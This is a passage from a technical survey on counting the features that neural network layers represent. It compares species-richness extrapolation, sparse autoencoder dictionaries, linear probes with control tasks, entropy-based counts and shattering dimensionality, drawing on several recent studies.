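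Forecasting what a larger sample would contain is more realistic, at least over a short range. According to Eriksson, such forecasts work well up to a doubling of the sample. Without further assumptions, they become unreliable when the additional sample is more than about log(n) times as large as the original, where n is the original's size and the logarithm is natural. For ten million tokens, that limit is about 16 times.

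Going further requires an assumption about the rarest species, usually that their prevalence follows a power law. If S is the number of species seen so far, then collecting r times as much additional data should reveal about

S × ((1 + r)^(f₁/S) − 1)

new ones. In the example above, f₁/S is 0.2, so 100 times as much additional data would reveal about 1.5 million new features, and 10,000 times as much would reveal about 5.3 million. The formula never settles on a total, because under a power law the number of features keeps growing for as long as the search continues. A real network's list of features must end somewhere, but the features seen so far don't show where.

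## Whether dictionary counts settle on a true number

Counting latents like species makes sense only if the same latents turn up in different dictionaries. If a layer has a fixed list of features and sparse autoencoders find them, dictionaries that differ in size, starting values or training text should largely agree. Several studies have found that they often don't. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reply that much of this disagreement would be expected even if the list were fixed, and that the most common features recur as their theory predicts.

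### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting makes a count grow without any new discovery. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as plain text, and a larger dictionary had three. One responded to letters, one to digits, and one to passages that encoded ordinary text.

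Absorption is harder to notice. A latent seems to stand for a broad property but stays off for many inputs that have it, because narrower latents cover them instead. Peng and colleagues found a clear case with single words starting with "a" in an embedding model, a network that turns a whole text into one vector. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one was on for 88% to 100% of the words starting with each of "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". In a dictionary of 2,048, the best latent for "a" was on for every "ah" word but for only 24% to 39% of the words with each of the other three prefixes. Separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of those words. Someone who looked at a few examples could label the latent "starts with a" and miss the exceptions.

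### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small. To find out what the extra latents contribute, they inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If inserting a latent lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller dictionary missed. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the combined one now adds it twice.

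Testing every combination of latents wasn't possible, so cosine similarity served as a shortcut. Adding a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one usually reduced the error if the latent's direction had a cosine below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. By that rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary were new compared with a dictionary half its size, and the other 879 were versions of latents the smaller dictionary already had. One of the new latents responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the error was 22% higher than elsewhere for the smaller dictionary and 13% higher for the larger one.

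So small dictionaries are incomplete, as expected if features outnumber latents. The second test raises a bigger problem for counting. Leask and colleagues took the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary and trained another autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, to rebuild each direction from about four of its own. It rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein as a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. These component directions closely resembled the latents of an ordinary 3,072-latent dictionary. This suggests that many latents in the large dictionary are combinations, like "red circle" in the coloured shapes example.

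The components explained 55% of the variance in the large dictionary's directions. By a rough calculation, random components would explain only about 8%, so the directions do share structure. But the other 45% could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, which is what a separate Einstein feature would have to encode. A network might also give related features overlapping directions, so overlap alone doesn't prove that a latent is a combination.

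### Different seeds and different amounts of data

An autoencoder starts training from random values, set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose found that changing only the seed produces substantially different latents. Peng and colleagues measured the overlap between dictionaries trained with different seeds on Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model. They paired latents from two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. Unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions almost never come that close, so the matches aren't due to chance. Dictionaries of 512 latents shared 92% of them, and dictionaries of 4,096 shared 87%, but dictionaries of 32,768 shared only 54%.

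The amount of training data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. It used a stricter matching rule. Each latent has one direction that detects it and another that rebuilds the activation vector, and both had to match those of the same reference latent with a cosine above 0.7. For one type of autoencoder, 2% of latents passed after training on 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Yet the 25-million and 50-million-token dictionaries preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did.

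A looser rule, requiring only that both directions lead to the same match, gave 67% to 83%. Such pairs can be meaningless, though. One joined a latent for medical words with a latent for mathematical expressions and code.

Ghosh and colleagues also describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) that makes the disagreement look less serious. The latents that change with the seed carry little of the information needed to reconstruct activations, and they lie in the same low-dimensional regions each time. Two dictionaries may therefore describe the same plane with different axes. The information would then be stable, but a researcher still wouldn't know how many latents to count in that plane.

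### Random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They gave 3,200 features random directions in 100 dimensions and made about 20 active at a time. They trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so both numbers matched the data.

When prevalence varied widely between features, as it seems to in language, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. A dictionary can therefore have the right number of latents and a fairly low error while missing most of the features.

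This test may be harder than recovering features from a real layer. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, typical interference is about 0.45, compared with 0.16 for 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type of dictionary recovered three.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different comparison for Gemma-2-2B. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on it and restricted how some parts could learn. One version kept the directions at their random starting values, and another let them move but required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values.

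The second version did nearly as well as full training. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for full training. In a test where one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it, its accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.90. It also matched full training in a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

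However, these directions were far from random by the end of training. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, so every latent could turn substantially towards a feature. The version with completely fixed directions is the fairer baseline, and it did clearly worse, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on editing, where full training scored just over 0.7.

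The most useful result for counting is that only 0.5% of the latents with fixed random directions were dead, compared with 0.1% after full training. Counting alive latents would therefore give more than 73,000 in both cases. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not as proof that autoencoders find nothing real.

### Features with more than one dimension

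The weekday circle is hard to count because it doesn't correspond to a single direction. Leask and colleagues cite a study by Engels and colleagues (2024), in which a group of GPT-2 latents traced such a circle. The circle could count as one feature, the day of the week, or as two, because a point on it has two coordinates. A dictionary whose latents can't be negative needs at least three directions to reach every point on the circle, but it could use seven, one for each day, or many more if it is large. All these dictionaries can describe the same seven points perfectly.

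Peng and colleagues suggest that ordinary features can produce curved shapes if they tend to be active together. They found small groups of latents that trace such shapes for dates and colours. If they are right, curved shapes don't rule out a fixed list of one-dimensional features. But a researcher still has to decide which group of latents to count.

### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues start from the linear representation hypothesis, x = Az, and assume that no two different sets of k active features can produce the same activation vector. They then prove that if the inputs cover every combination of k features, at varied enough strengths, no other dictionary can rebuild the vectors exactly with fewer active latents. A dictionary with fewer than M latents would sometimes need at least twice as many active ones.

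The coloured shapes don't meet these conditions, which is why nine latents could describe them with only one active at a time. No shape is both red and blue, and every strength is 1. Real text also leaves out many combinations, so the theorem may not apply to it exactly.

Their main result, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. Let p_i be the prevalence of feature i, and let T(m) be the total prevalence of all the features after the m most common. A dictionary of size m recovers feature i if

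p_i ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M.

The proof begins with a dictionary of the m most common features. It makes errors only when a rarer feature is active, so its average error is at most proportional to T(m). Peng and colleagues assume that the trained dictionary does nearly as well. If feature i is much more common than T(m), the trained dictionary must therefore be accurate on most inputs that contain it.

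Inputs with the same k active features lie in a flat, k-dimensional piece of the space. To rebuild all of them accurately, the dictionary needs k latents that span almost the same piece. If several such pieces share only feature i, they cross along its direction. The matching groups of latents must cross there too, so a latent must point in nearly that direction.

This argument works only if features also occur separately. If trees and pavements always appeared together, one latent could represent both. A separate theorem covers hierarchies, where a narrow feature such as "jazz" never occurs without a broad one such as "music".

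The theory makes three predictions:

- Many latents in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both.
- A large enough dictionary should have latents for both a broad property and its narrower versions, so broad latents that disappear through splitting should eventually return.

The proven guarantee is much weaker than these predictions. If prevalence falls with rank i as i^(−α), with α above 1, the guarantee for a dictionary of m latents covers on the order of m^(1−1/α) features. (Here α is the whole exponent, which Michaud and colleagues wrote as 1 + α.) With a million latents and α = 2, that is about 1,000 features. With α = 1.2, the steepest slope Peter and Søgaard measured, it is about ten.

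Those figures also leave out the constant C. With 32 active features, the proof gives a C above 10^77, so the theorem is not useful for a dictionary of practical size. Peng and colleagues call the guarantee fairly weak, and in their simulations autoencoders recovered a much larger share of the features than it guarantees.

Training may also fail to produce the nearly optimal dictionary that the theorem assumes. With Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the dictionary had room for all 3,200 features, which makes T(m) zero. A nearly optimal dictionary should therefore have recovered every feature, but the best autoencoder recovered 43%. It found mostly common features, which does fit the theory.

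### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions by training TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and the open model Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. The training data came from about 90 million texts. They increased the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as dictionary size grew. The table gives the number of latents whose directions had a match in every larger dictionary.

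| Dictionary size | Gemini | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 303 (59%) | 259 (51%) |
| 4,096 | 2,974 (73%) | 2,841 (69%) |
| 32,768 | 15,881 (48%) | 12,750 (39%) |

These figures are high, given how much a dictionary changes with the seed alone. At 32,768 latents, 48% of the Gemini directions matched in both larger dictionaries, while 54% matched in a dictionary of the same size with a different seed. More common latents were also more likely to persist. In the dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent is more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time.

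If each persistent latent is a separate feature, the Gemini model has at least 16,000 features. But the number of persistent latents still rises steeply as the dictionary grows, so it gives no upper limit.

Latents with similar directions can still differ in meaning. The latent for "a" in the 2,048-latent dictionary has a cosine of about 0.9 with the one in the largest dictionary, but it is inactive for most words starting with "ab", "ap" or "as". Peng and colleagues therefore also compared latents by when they were active. By that measure, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents persisted from the 4,096-latent dictionary.

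For the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Any two dictionaries for the same model shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components from the same collections shared at most 15%, and typically about 1%. This baseline is fairly easy to beat, because principal components can rotate freely when their variances are similar. The collections also overlapped, with only two of the ten pairs having no dataset in common. Even so, 26% is far more than chance would produce.

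The third test used three hierarchies: the first letters of words, the locations of cities, and the classification of species. For each category, the researchers chose the best latent on half the data and tested it on the rest, using a score that penalises both missed members and false alarms. At every level of every hierarchy, one of the two largest dictionaries had the highest average score.

Part of that rise could come from having more latents to choose from. Korznikov and colleagues make this point about similar tests, in which even random directions do well if there are tens of thousands of them. Running the same test on random dictionaries of each size would show how large the effect is.

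Individual cases where a broad latent disappears and then returns are harder to explain this way. In the dictionary of 131,072 latents, a single latent was again on for 93% to 100% of the words in each of the four "a" groups, and the dictionary also had separate latents for "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". Several other letters followed the same pattern.

All these results come from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream of language models as a natural next thing to study. An embedding summarises a whole text so that a search engine can compare it with others. A language model's residual stream also carries the intermediate results needed to predict the next token, and these may not divide into features as neatly.

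### How many latents should be active

The two sides may disagree partly because they used different levels of sparsity. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents in the smaller dictionaries too, the latent for "a" no longer disappeared at middle sizes. They concluded that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. Merging "starts with a" and "starts with ab" into a single direction lets a dictionary use one active latent instead of two.

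Leask and colleagues' dictionaries used about 42 to 44 active latents on average at every size from 3,072 to 98,304. If larger dictionaries need more active latents, the Einstein latent could be a combination because the autoencoder had too few to represent the parts separately. Peng and colleagues suspect the same of the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, where latents for San Francisco landmarks have similar directions. In their own dictionaries, the typical cosine between latents for different letter combinations fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072, as one would expect if merged directions were separating.

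But they treat the latents of the largest dictionary as the basic units and describe smaller dictionaries as mixtures of them. For example, one latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and they broke it down into separate latents from the largest dictionary. Leask and colleagues did the reverse, building a large dictionary's latents out of smaller ones. When directions overlap, both descriptions are often possible, so a successful decomposition doesn't show which set is basic. A better test would be to repeat Leask and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 with increasing numbers of active latents and see whether the large dictionary's latents still break down into the same parts.

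The critics have shown that the number of alive latents doesn't measure M, even when a dictionary scores well on standard tests, but they haven't ruled out a fixed list. Peng and colleagues have good evidence that many common latents reflect something stable in the embeddings, since they persist across changes in size and training text. The evidence is much weaker for rare latents, which make up most of a large dictionary and would determine the total.

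### An entropy-based count

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) weight each latent by how much the network uses it, rather than trying to decide which latents are real. They add up each latent's activations over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents to get its share. Applying the effective-rank formula, e^H, to these shares instead of to eigenvalues gives a count, F, that can exceed d but not m. For example, four latents with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give a count of 2.6. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry the same features without interference.

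In a test on 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons, the count had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the networks' weights. The count therefore ranks networks well, but a high correlation doesn't show that the count itself is right.

Small transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence provide some evidence for the count itself. The count settled at 12 for reversing and 10 for sorting, both in networks trained from scratch and in networks compiled from a program. Performance fell when the researchers compressed the compiled networks into fewer dimensions than the count. These tasks use the same features on almost every input, so superposition could not save space.

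Bereska and colleagues tested whether the count depends on dictionary size, using a network with 64 hidden neurons trained on three tasks. Each task was to say whether four particular bits of the input contained an odd number of ones. They then trained dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents, varying the strength of a penalty on total activation. At a penalty of 0.1 or somewhat more, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01, the count kept growing across all the sizes they tried, because the autoencoder split features into finer pieces. At 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

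So a count can settle only once someone has chosen the penalty, and levelling off doesn't prove that the choice was right. In the coloured shapes example, the layer has six features, but the penalty favours a latent for each of the nine combinations, so the count could stay at nine however large the dictionary became. Peng and colleagues' results suggest a related problem, since too much sparsity merges features. The right level of sparsity depends on k, which is unknown for real language models.

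Bereska and colleagues also applied the method to Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using existing dictionaries. In one MLP layer, about 21,000 latents were active at least once, but the entropy-based count was 5,600. (A plot in the same paper puts the peak for that layer at about 10,000.) The entropy-based count is lower because rare latents add almost nothing to it, as with effective rank. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings, and advise against reading it as a literal number of features.

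## Counting concepts with probes

To count concepts with probes, a researcher lists candidate concepts, trains a linear probe for each one at each layer, and counts the concepts that score above some threshold on held-out data. These concepts are named from the start, whereas a researcher who counts eigenvalues or latents still has to work out what they stand for. Each probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, usually adds a constant called the bias, and predicts that the input has the concept if the total is above zero.

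Lists of probed concepts are usually short. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar et al., 2026) tested 12 concepts, such as a word's part of speech, at every layer in 19 checkpoints of each of two Pythia models. The tests are thorough for those 12 concepts, but they don't provide an estimate of how many concepts Pythia has.

### How much a probe can memorise

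The score has to come from held-out data because a linear probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels, including random ones. Thomas Cover worked out how many in 1965. A linear probe divides the space of activation vectors with a flat boundary, and Cover counted the ways of labelling n points that such a boundary can reproduce. The points must be in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line. The number is then

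2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) proves this by adding one point at a time. Some labellings of the existing points can be produced by a boundary that passes through the new point. Shifting that boundary slightly to either side gives the new point either label, so each of these labellings becomes two. Every other labelling allows only one label for the new point. Requiring the boundary to pass through a point removes one dimension, so the number of labellings that double is the count for the same number of points in d − 1 dimensions. For example, a straight line can produce all 8 labellings of three points in a plane, and a single cut can produce 6 labellings of three points on a line. Four points in a plane therefore have 8 + 6 = 14 possible labellings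 out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are those that give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels.

When n is d + 1 or less, the formula gives 2^n, the number of possible labellings. (Orhan's version considers only boundaries through the origin, and the bias adds one dimension to it.) At a width of 4,096, a probe can therefore fit any labels for 4,097 inputs. It can fit half of all labellings of 8,194 inputs, and this share falls sharply around that point, from about 98% at 8,000 inputs to about 1% at 8,400. A perfect training score on 4,000 labelled sentences is thus no evidence that the layer represents the concept.

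Real activations may be harder to memorise than this. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that data concentrated on low-dimensional structures usually aren't in general position. If the data lie on several pieces, most labellings become impossible once the number of points passes twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans, which can be far below 2d. But researchers rarely know the pieces, so the training score remains hard to interpret.

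Held-out data solve the problem of memorised inputs, but the count still depends on the accuracy threshold. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 meaningless yes-or-no labellings, each on 100 held-out inputs. About 28 will pass a 60% threshold by chance. Probably none will pass a 70% threshold, but it may exclude real concepts that the layer represents weakly. More test inputs allow a lower threshold. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare concepts, because a probe that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time about a concept that occurs in 1% of inputs.

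### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can do well even on held-out sentences by memorising words it saw in training. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much this helps probes of ELMo, an early language model. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's score on the real tags minus its score on the random ones.

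| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

A researcher who accepted every concept above 70% would have counted the random tags as a concept. The more flexible probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends using the simplest probe that will do, reporting its control score, and repeating the test with different seeds and data splits.

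Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a concept best. The linear probe's accuracy was slightly lower on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because word identities are easier to read there.

But subtracting the control score can hide concepts that a layer does represent. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that inflection, such as whether a word is plural, has high selectivity at all depths in newer language models. The identity of the underlying word has selectivity near zero, so a count based on selectivity would leave it out, even though probes predict it well in the early layers. The selectivity is probably low because a probe must also identify the word to do well on this kind of control task, so subtracting the control score removes most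 of the score for word identity.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or an object's colour, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A small nonlinear probe tried to predict the answer from the activations, and a prediction counted as correct if the answer was among the probe's top ten choices. For object colours, the probe scored between 82% and 88% in all six models, but a control probe trained on shuffled answers scored between 88% and 99%. There are so few common colours that a list of the ten most frequent nearly always includes the right one, whatever the object. The high scores therefore don't show that the probe found object colour in any of the six models.

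Nadaf required a selectivity of at least 5 points, so none of the six results counted. Because all six concern the same task, counting them as concepts would have repeated one mistake across six models. Failing the check doesn't show that the models lack information about colour, since a control that scores 88% or more leaves the real probe very little room to do better. Scoring only the probe's first choice would be a more informative test.

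### Steering without decoding

The same study also found the opposite problem, where a model can do a task even though the decoder can't find the answer in its activations. Nadaf computed a function vector by averaging a model's activations over 15 prompts with solved examples of a task and subtracting the average over 15 prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the residual stream at a suitable strength often made the model do the task without any examples.

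Nadaf compared this steering with the logit lens, which uses the model's own final step to turn activations from earlier layers into scores for the next token. Unlike a probe, the logit lens has no weights to train. Nadaf counted a task as steerable if steering produced correct answers more than 10% of the time, and as decodable if the right token was among the lens's top ten for more than 10% of inputs at the best layer.

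| | Steerable | Not steerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Decodable** | 58 | 3 |
| **Not decodable** | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf found more tasks that were steerable but not decodable than tasks that were decodable but not steerable, the kind Nadaf had expected to find. In the clearest case, steering made Llama-3.1-8B name the right capital 88% of the time, while the lens had the right token in its top ten for at most 5.6% of countries.

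The nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten steerable but undecodable cases, including this one. The other five passed no decoding test, but three of them came from the colour task, where the probe had little chance of detecting anything, so the five are weaker evidence of hidden information than their number suggests.

The lens and the steering test also measure the model in different states. The lens read activations from prompts without steering, and at the last layer it gives the model's actual predictions. Its best score for capitals came at that layer, so the unsteered model seldom ranked the right capital among its ten most likely next tokens. Steering may have caused the model to retrieve a fact it wasn't already retrieving. This fits Nadaf's interpretation that function vectors encode an instruction, such as "find the capital", which later layers carry out. If so,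 a probe count can miss knowledge that is stored in the model's weights and reaches the activations only when a task requires it.

### A count for arithmetic

Arithmetic is one of the few subjects whose concepts a researcher can list fairly completely. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad et al., 2026) lists 108 concepts for two-digit addition and multiplication. The list includes digits, carries, partial products, simple properties such as whether a number is even, and 20 combinations of these. For example, in 23 × 17 = 391, the units partial product is 3 × 7 = 21, and the units carry is 2.

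Kumar and colleagues tested five layers in each of three models with a width of 4,096: GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They used only problems that the model answered correctly and read the activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. Testing 108 concepts in each layer gave them 1,620 combinations of concept, layer and model, which they call cells.

To test whether the last digit of the answer was decodable, they grouped the problems by that digit and averaged the activation vectors in each group. They then shuffled the digits among the problems 1,000 times and recalculated the averages each time. They counted a direction if the real averages were more spread out along it than the averages from 99% of the shuffles, and they called a concept decodable if it had at least one such direction.

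By this test, 1,445 of the 1,620 cells (89%) were decodable. At a 1% error rate, about 16 would pass by chance. But this is a lower standard than "decodable" suggests, because a cell can pass when group averages differ even if a probe can't predict the value for a new problem. A small difference between averages can be reliable over thousands of problems and still be too small to classify any one of them.

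Each concept's directions span a subspace, and the median subspace had nine dimensions. This number may reflect the concepts more than the network. A digit has ten possible values, and ten averages measured from their overall mean span at most nine dimensions, so any digit whose averages differ in as many directions as possible would give nine.

The total of 1,445 is much larger than the number of separate features because it includes each of 108 concepts up to 15 times, across layers and models. The concepts also share directions. Depending on the model and task, 78% to 91% of pairs had subspaces closer together than expected by chance.

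Much of this overlap follows from arithmetic. Answers to multiplication problems end in 1 when the units partial product is 1, 21 or 81. The average activation vector for answers ending in 1 is therefore a weighted average of the average vectors for those three products. If a layer represents only the partial product, the last digit of the answer will still pass the test, just as "dog head" can pass in a layer that detects only snouts, fur and eyes.

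Kumar and colleagues tried to separate such cases using the shapes that a concept's values trace out. For example, the last digits 0 to 9 might lie around a circle. They removed the directions of related concepts and checked whether the evidence for the shape, compared with a simple curve, grew stronger or weaker. It grew stronger in only 19% of 1,330 tests, and in none of the 217 tests of answer digits and carries. They call the other 81% of shapes "inherited" from related concepts. Inherited concepts may still have features of their own, because a concept that depends entirely on others would normally fail the test even if it had its own feature.

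The total also depends on how finely the researchers divide the subject into concepts. They named 41 single concepts for addition, which can form 820 pairs, but tested only ten combinations. If the average activation vector changes with the units digit, it will usually also change with the combination of units digit and carry. Testing more combinations could therefore raise the count by hundreds without revealing anything new about the models.

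However, the list omits any concept that nobody thought to test, and the prompts cover almost nothing the models know about other subjects. In the addition problems, the strongest direction outside a concept's subspace had, on average, six to eight times the variance that noise would produce, so a lot of structure remained. Some of it could belong to other concepts on the list, because each measurement removed only one concept's subspace. Removing all the listed subspaces at once would better test whether the list was complete.

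Another way to check coverage is to reverse the probe and predict the activations from the concepts, as *Beyond Decodability* (2026) does for speech models. In the top layers of a model tuned to identify speakers, ordinary probes could still decode phonetic information, but phonetic features explained almost none of the variation in the activations. A probe count gives such a concept the same weight as one that explains most of the variation.

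### Testing every split

Neuroscientists have a measure that doesn't require a list of named concepts. They start with a fixed set of conditions, such as the pictures an animal sees in an experiment, and test every way of splitting them into two equal groups. If the pictures vary in colour, shape and size, with two options for each, there are eight conditions and 35 equal splits. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* trains a linear classifier on each of the 35 splits and averages their accuracy to get the shattering dimensionality. One can also count the splits whose accuracy passes a threshold.

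If colour, shape and size each have their own perpendicular direction and nothing else affects the activations, the eight conditions form the corners of a cube, and a flat boundary can make seven of the 35 splits. Three of these are colour, shape and size. The other four separate a corner and its three neighbours from the remaining corners, and have no everyday names. If the activations also depend on combinations, such as being both red and round, the eight points can spread out over seven dimensions. All 35 splits are then possible, as Cover's formula implies for d + 1 points in d dimensions.

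Three features can give seven decodable splits, or a layer can make all 35 decodable without having 35 separate features. The measure's main addition to a probing count is to show how many decodable properties come from the arrangement of the points. The number of splits grows so quickly that testing them all is practical for only a few conditions. With 32 conditions there are about 300 million splits, so a researcher would have to test a sample.

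Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, explain that random, high-dimensional activity lets a linear readout make many different splits, but what the readout learns from some conditions transfers poorly to others. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes a test of such transfer, in which researchers train a classifier to tell circles from triangles using only red shapes, then test it on blue ones. The classifier should succeed if shape has its own direction regardless of colour.

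Passing this second test is better evidence of a feature than a high score under familiar conditions. For a language model, a researcher could train a probe for "the user intends harm" on requests about fraud and test it on requests about weapons. If the probe failed, it might have learned to detect fraud instead of harmful intent.

### Probes on dictionary latents

If a dictionary's latents matched a model's features, they should make good inputs for probes. A probe for "mentions a living room" would need one living-room latent rather than thousands of activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. Most of the tests used Gemma-2-9B.

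The standard methods, including ordinary linear probes, used all the activations, while the latent probes used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They did this first with only the standard methods, then with the latent probes added. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

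A latent probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding the latent probes slightly lowered the average test score. They didn't help when training examples were scarce, when one class was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong. They often did worse than ordinary linear probes when the test examples differed from the training ones, such as being in another language. Ordinary probes also did better in a Google DeepMind comparison on harmful intent.

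The size of the dictionary made relatively little difference to how well the latent probes detected named concepts, even though the main experiments included dictionaries of 16,000 and one million latents. Probes with 128 latents did better than those with 16, which suggests that many named concepts are spread over several latents. But for "living room", a probe with only the living-room latent did better than one with eight latents on text that differed from the training data. Since some concepts correspond to one latent and others to many, a count of latents can't be converted into a count of named concepts.

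The comparison was a hard test for dictionaries because it used the layer where ordinary methods did best and tested concepts that people chose. Even a perfect dictionary of the model's features could lose to an ordinary probe if the model has no single feature for "front-page headline", because the probe can combine weak clues from all the activations. The results are a good reason not to use dictionaries to test for named concepts when labelled data are available. They are weaker evidence about whether dictionaries find features that nobody has named.

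### Readable and used

A probe can detect a concept that has no effect on the model's output. To test whether a concept has an effect, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) did this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using small transformers trained on sequences such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open.

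Probes could estimate from the residual stream how many brackets were open. In the harder versions of the task, their estimates correlated with the true number at about 0.67, but removing the directions the probes used didn't reduce accuracy in those versions. The researchers then blocked the attention link from each closing position to the bracket it had to match. Accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart fell by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one point.

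This is strong evidence about the attention link, but weaker evidence that the models did not use the number of open brackets. Barez and colleagues note that a network can still perform well after information is removed if it has another copy or another way to get the answer. Further experiments by Sharma and colleagues suggest that the removed directions help determine where attention goes. The models also had only two layers, and a larger model might combine information in ways that depend less on a single link.

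In the arithmetic study, many readable concepts affected the answer. Kumar and colleagues replaced the part of the activation vector that followed a concept's shape with its average value, and compared the effect with replacing random directions. In about 42% of the 1,330 tests, the model's score for the correct answer changed by more than their threshold. When they also required strong evidence for the shape and evidence that it belonged to the concept itself, only 46 tests passed.

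## Why the estimates differ by orders of magnitude

The estimates so far range from about ten to about 12 million. The lowest is the participation ratio in the middle layers of a GPT-2-sized model, and the highest is the number of alive latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The models differ, so some of the gap could reflect a real difference between them. But most of it would remain if researchers applied every method to the same layer. The easiest way to see why is to start with an artificial layer whose features we already know.

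### A layer with known features

Suppose a layer has width d = 100 and M features, where M is either 10,000 or one million. Each feature's direction is a random unit vector. The features are uncorrelated, about five are active on any input, and their strengths vary continuously.

The participation ratio depends on the variances of the feature values, v₁ to v_M. The eigenvalues add up to the total of these variances, because every feature's direction has length 1. To get the sum of the squared eigenvalues, we take every pair of features, including each feature paired with itself, and add up the product of the pair's variances times the squared overlap of their directions. The squared overlap is 1 for a feature paired with itself. For two different features it averages 1/d, because a direction's squared overlaps with d perpendicular axes add up to 1.

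Let S be the sum of the squared variances divided by the square of their sum. Writing PR for the participation ratio, we get

1/PR ≈ S + (1 − S)/d

If all the features have the same variance, S is 1/M. The participation ratio is then about 99 for 10,000 features and about 100 for a million, so 990,000 extra features raise it by about one.

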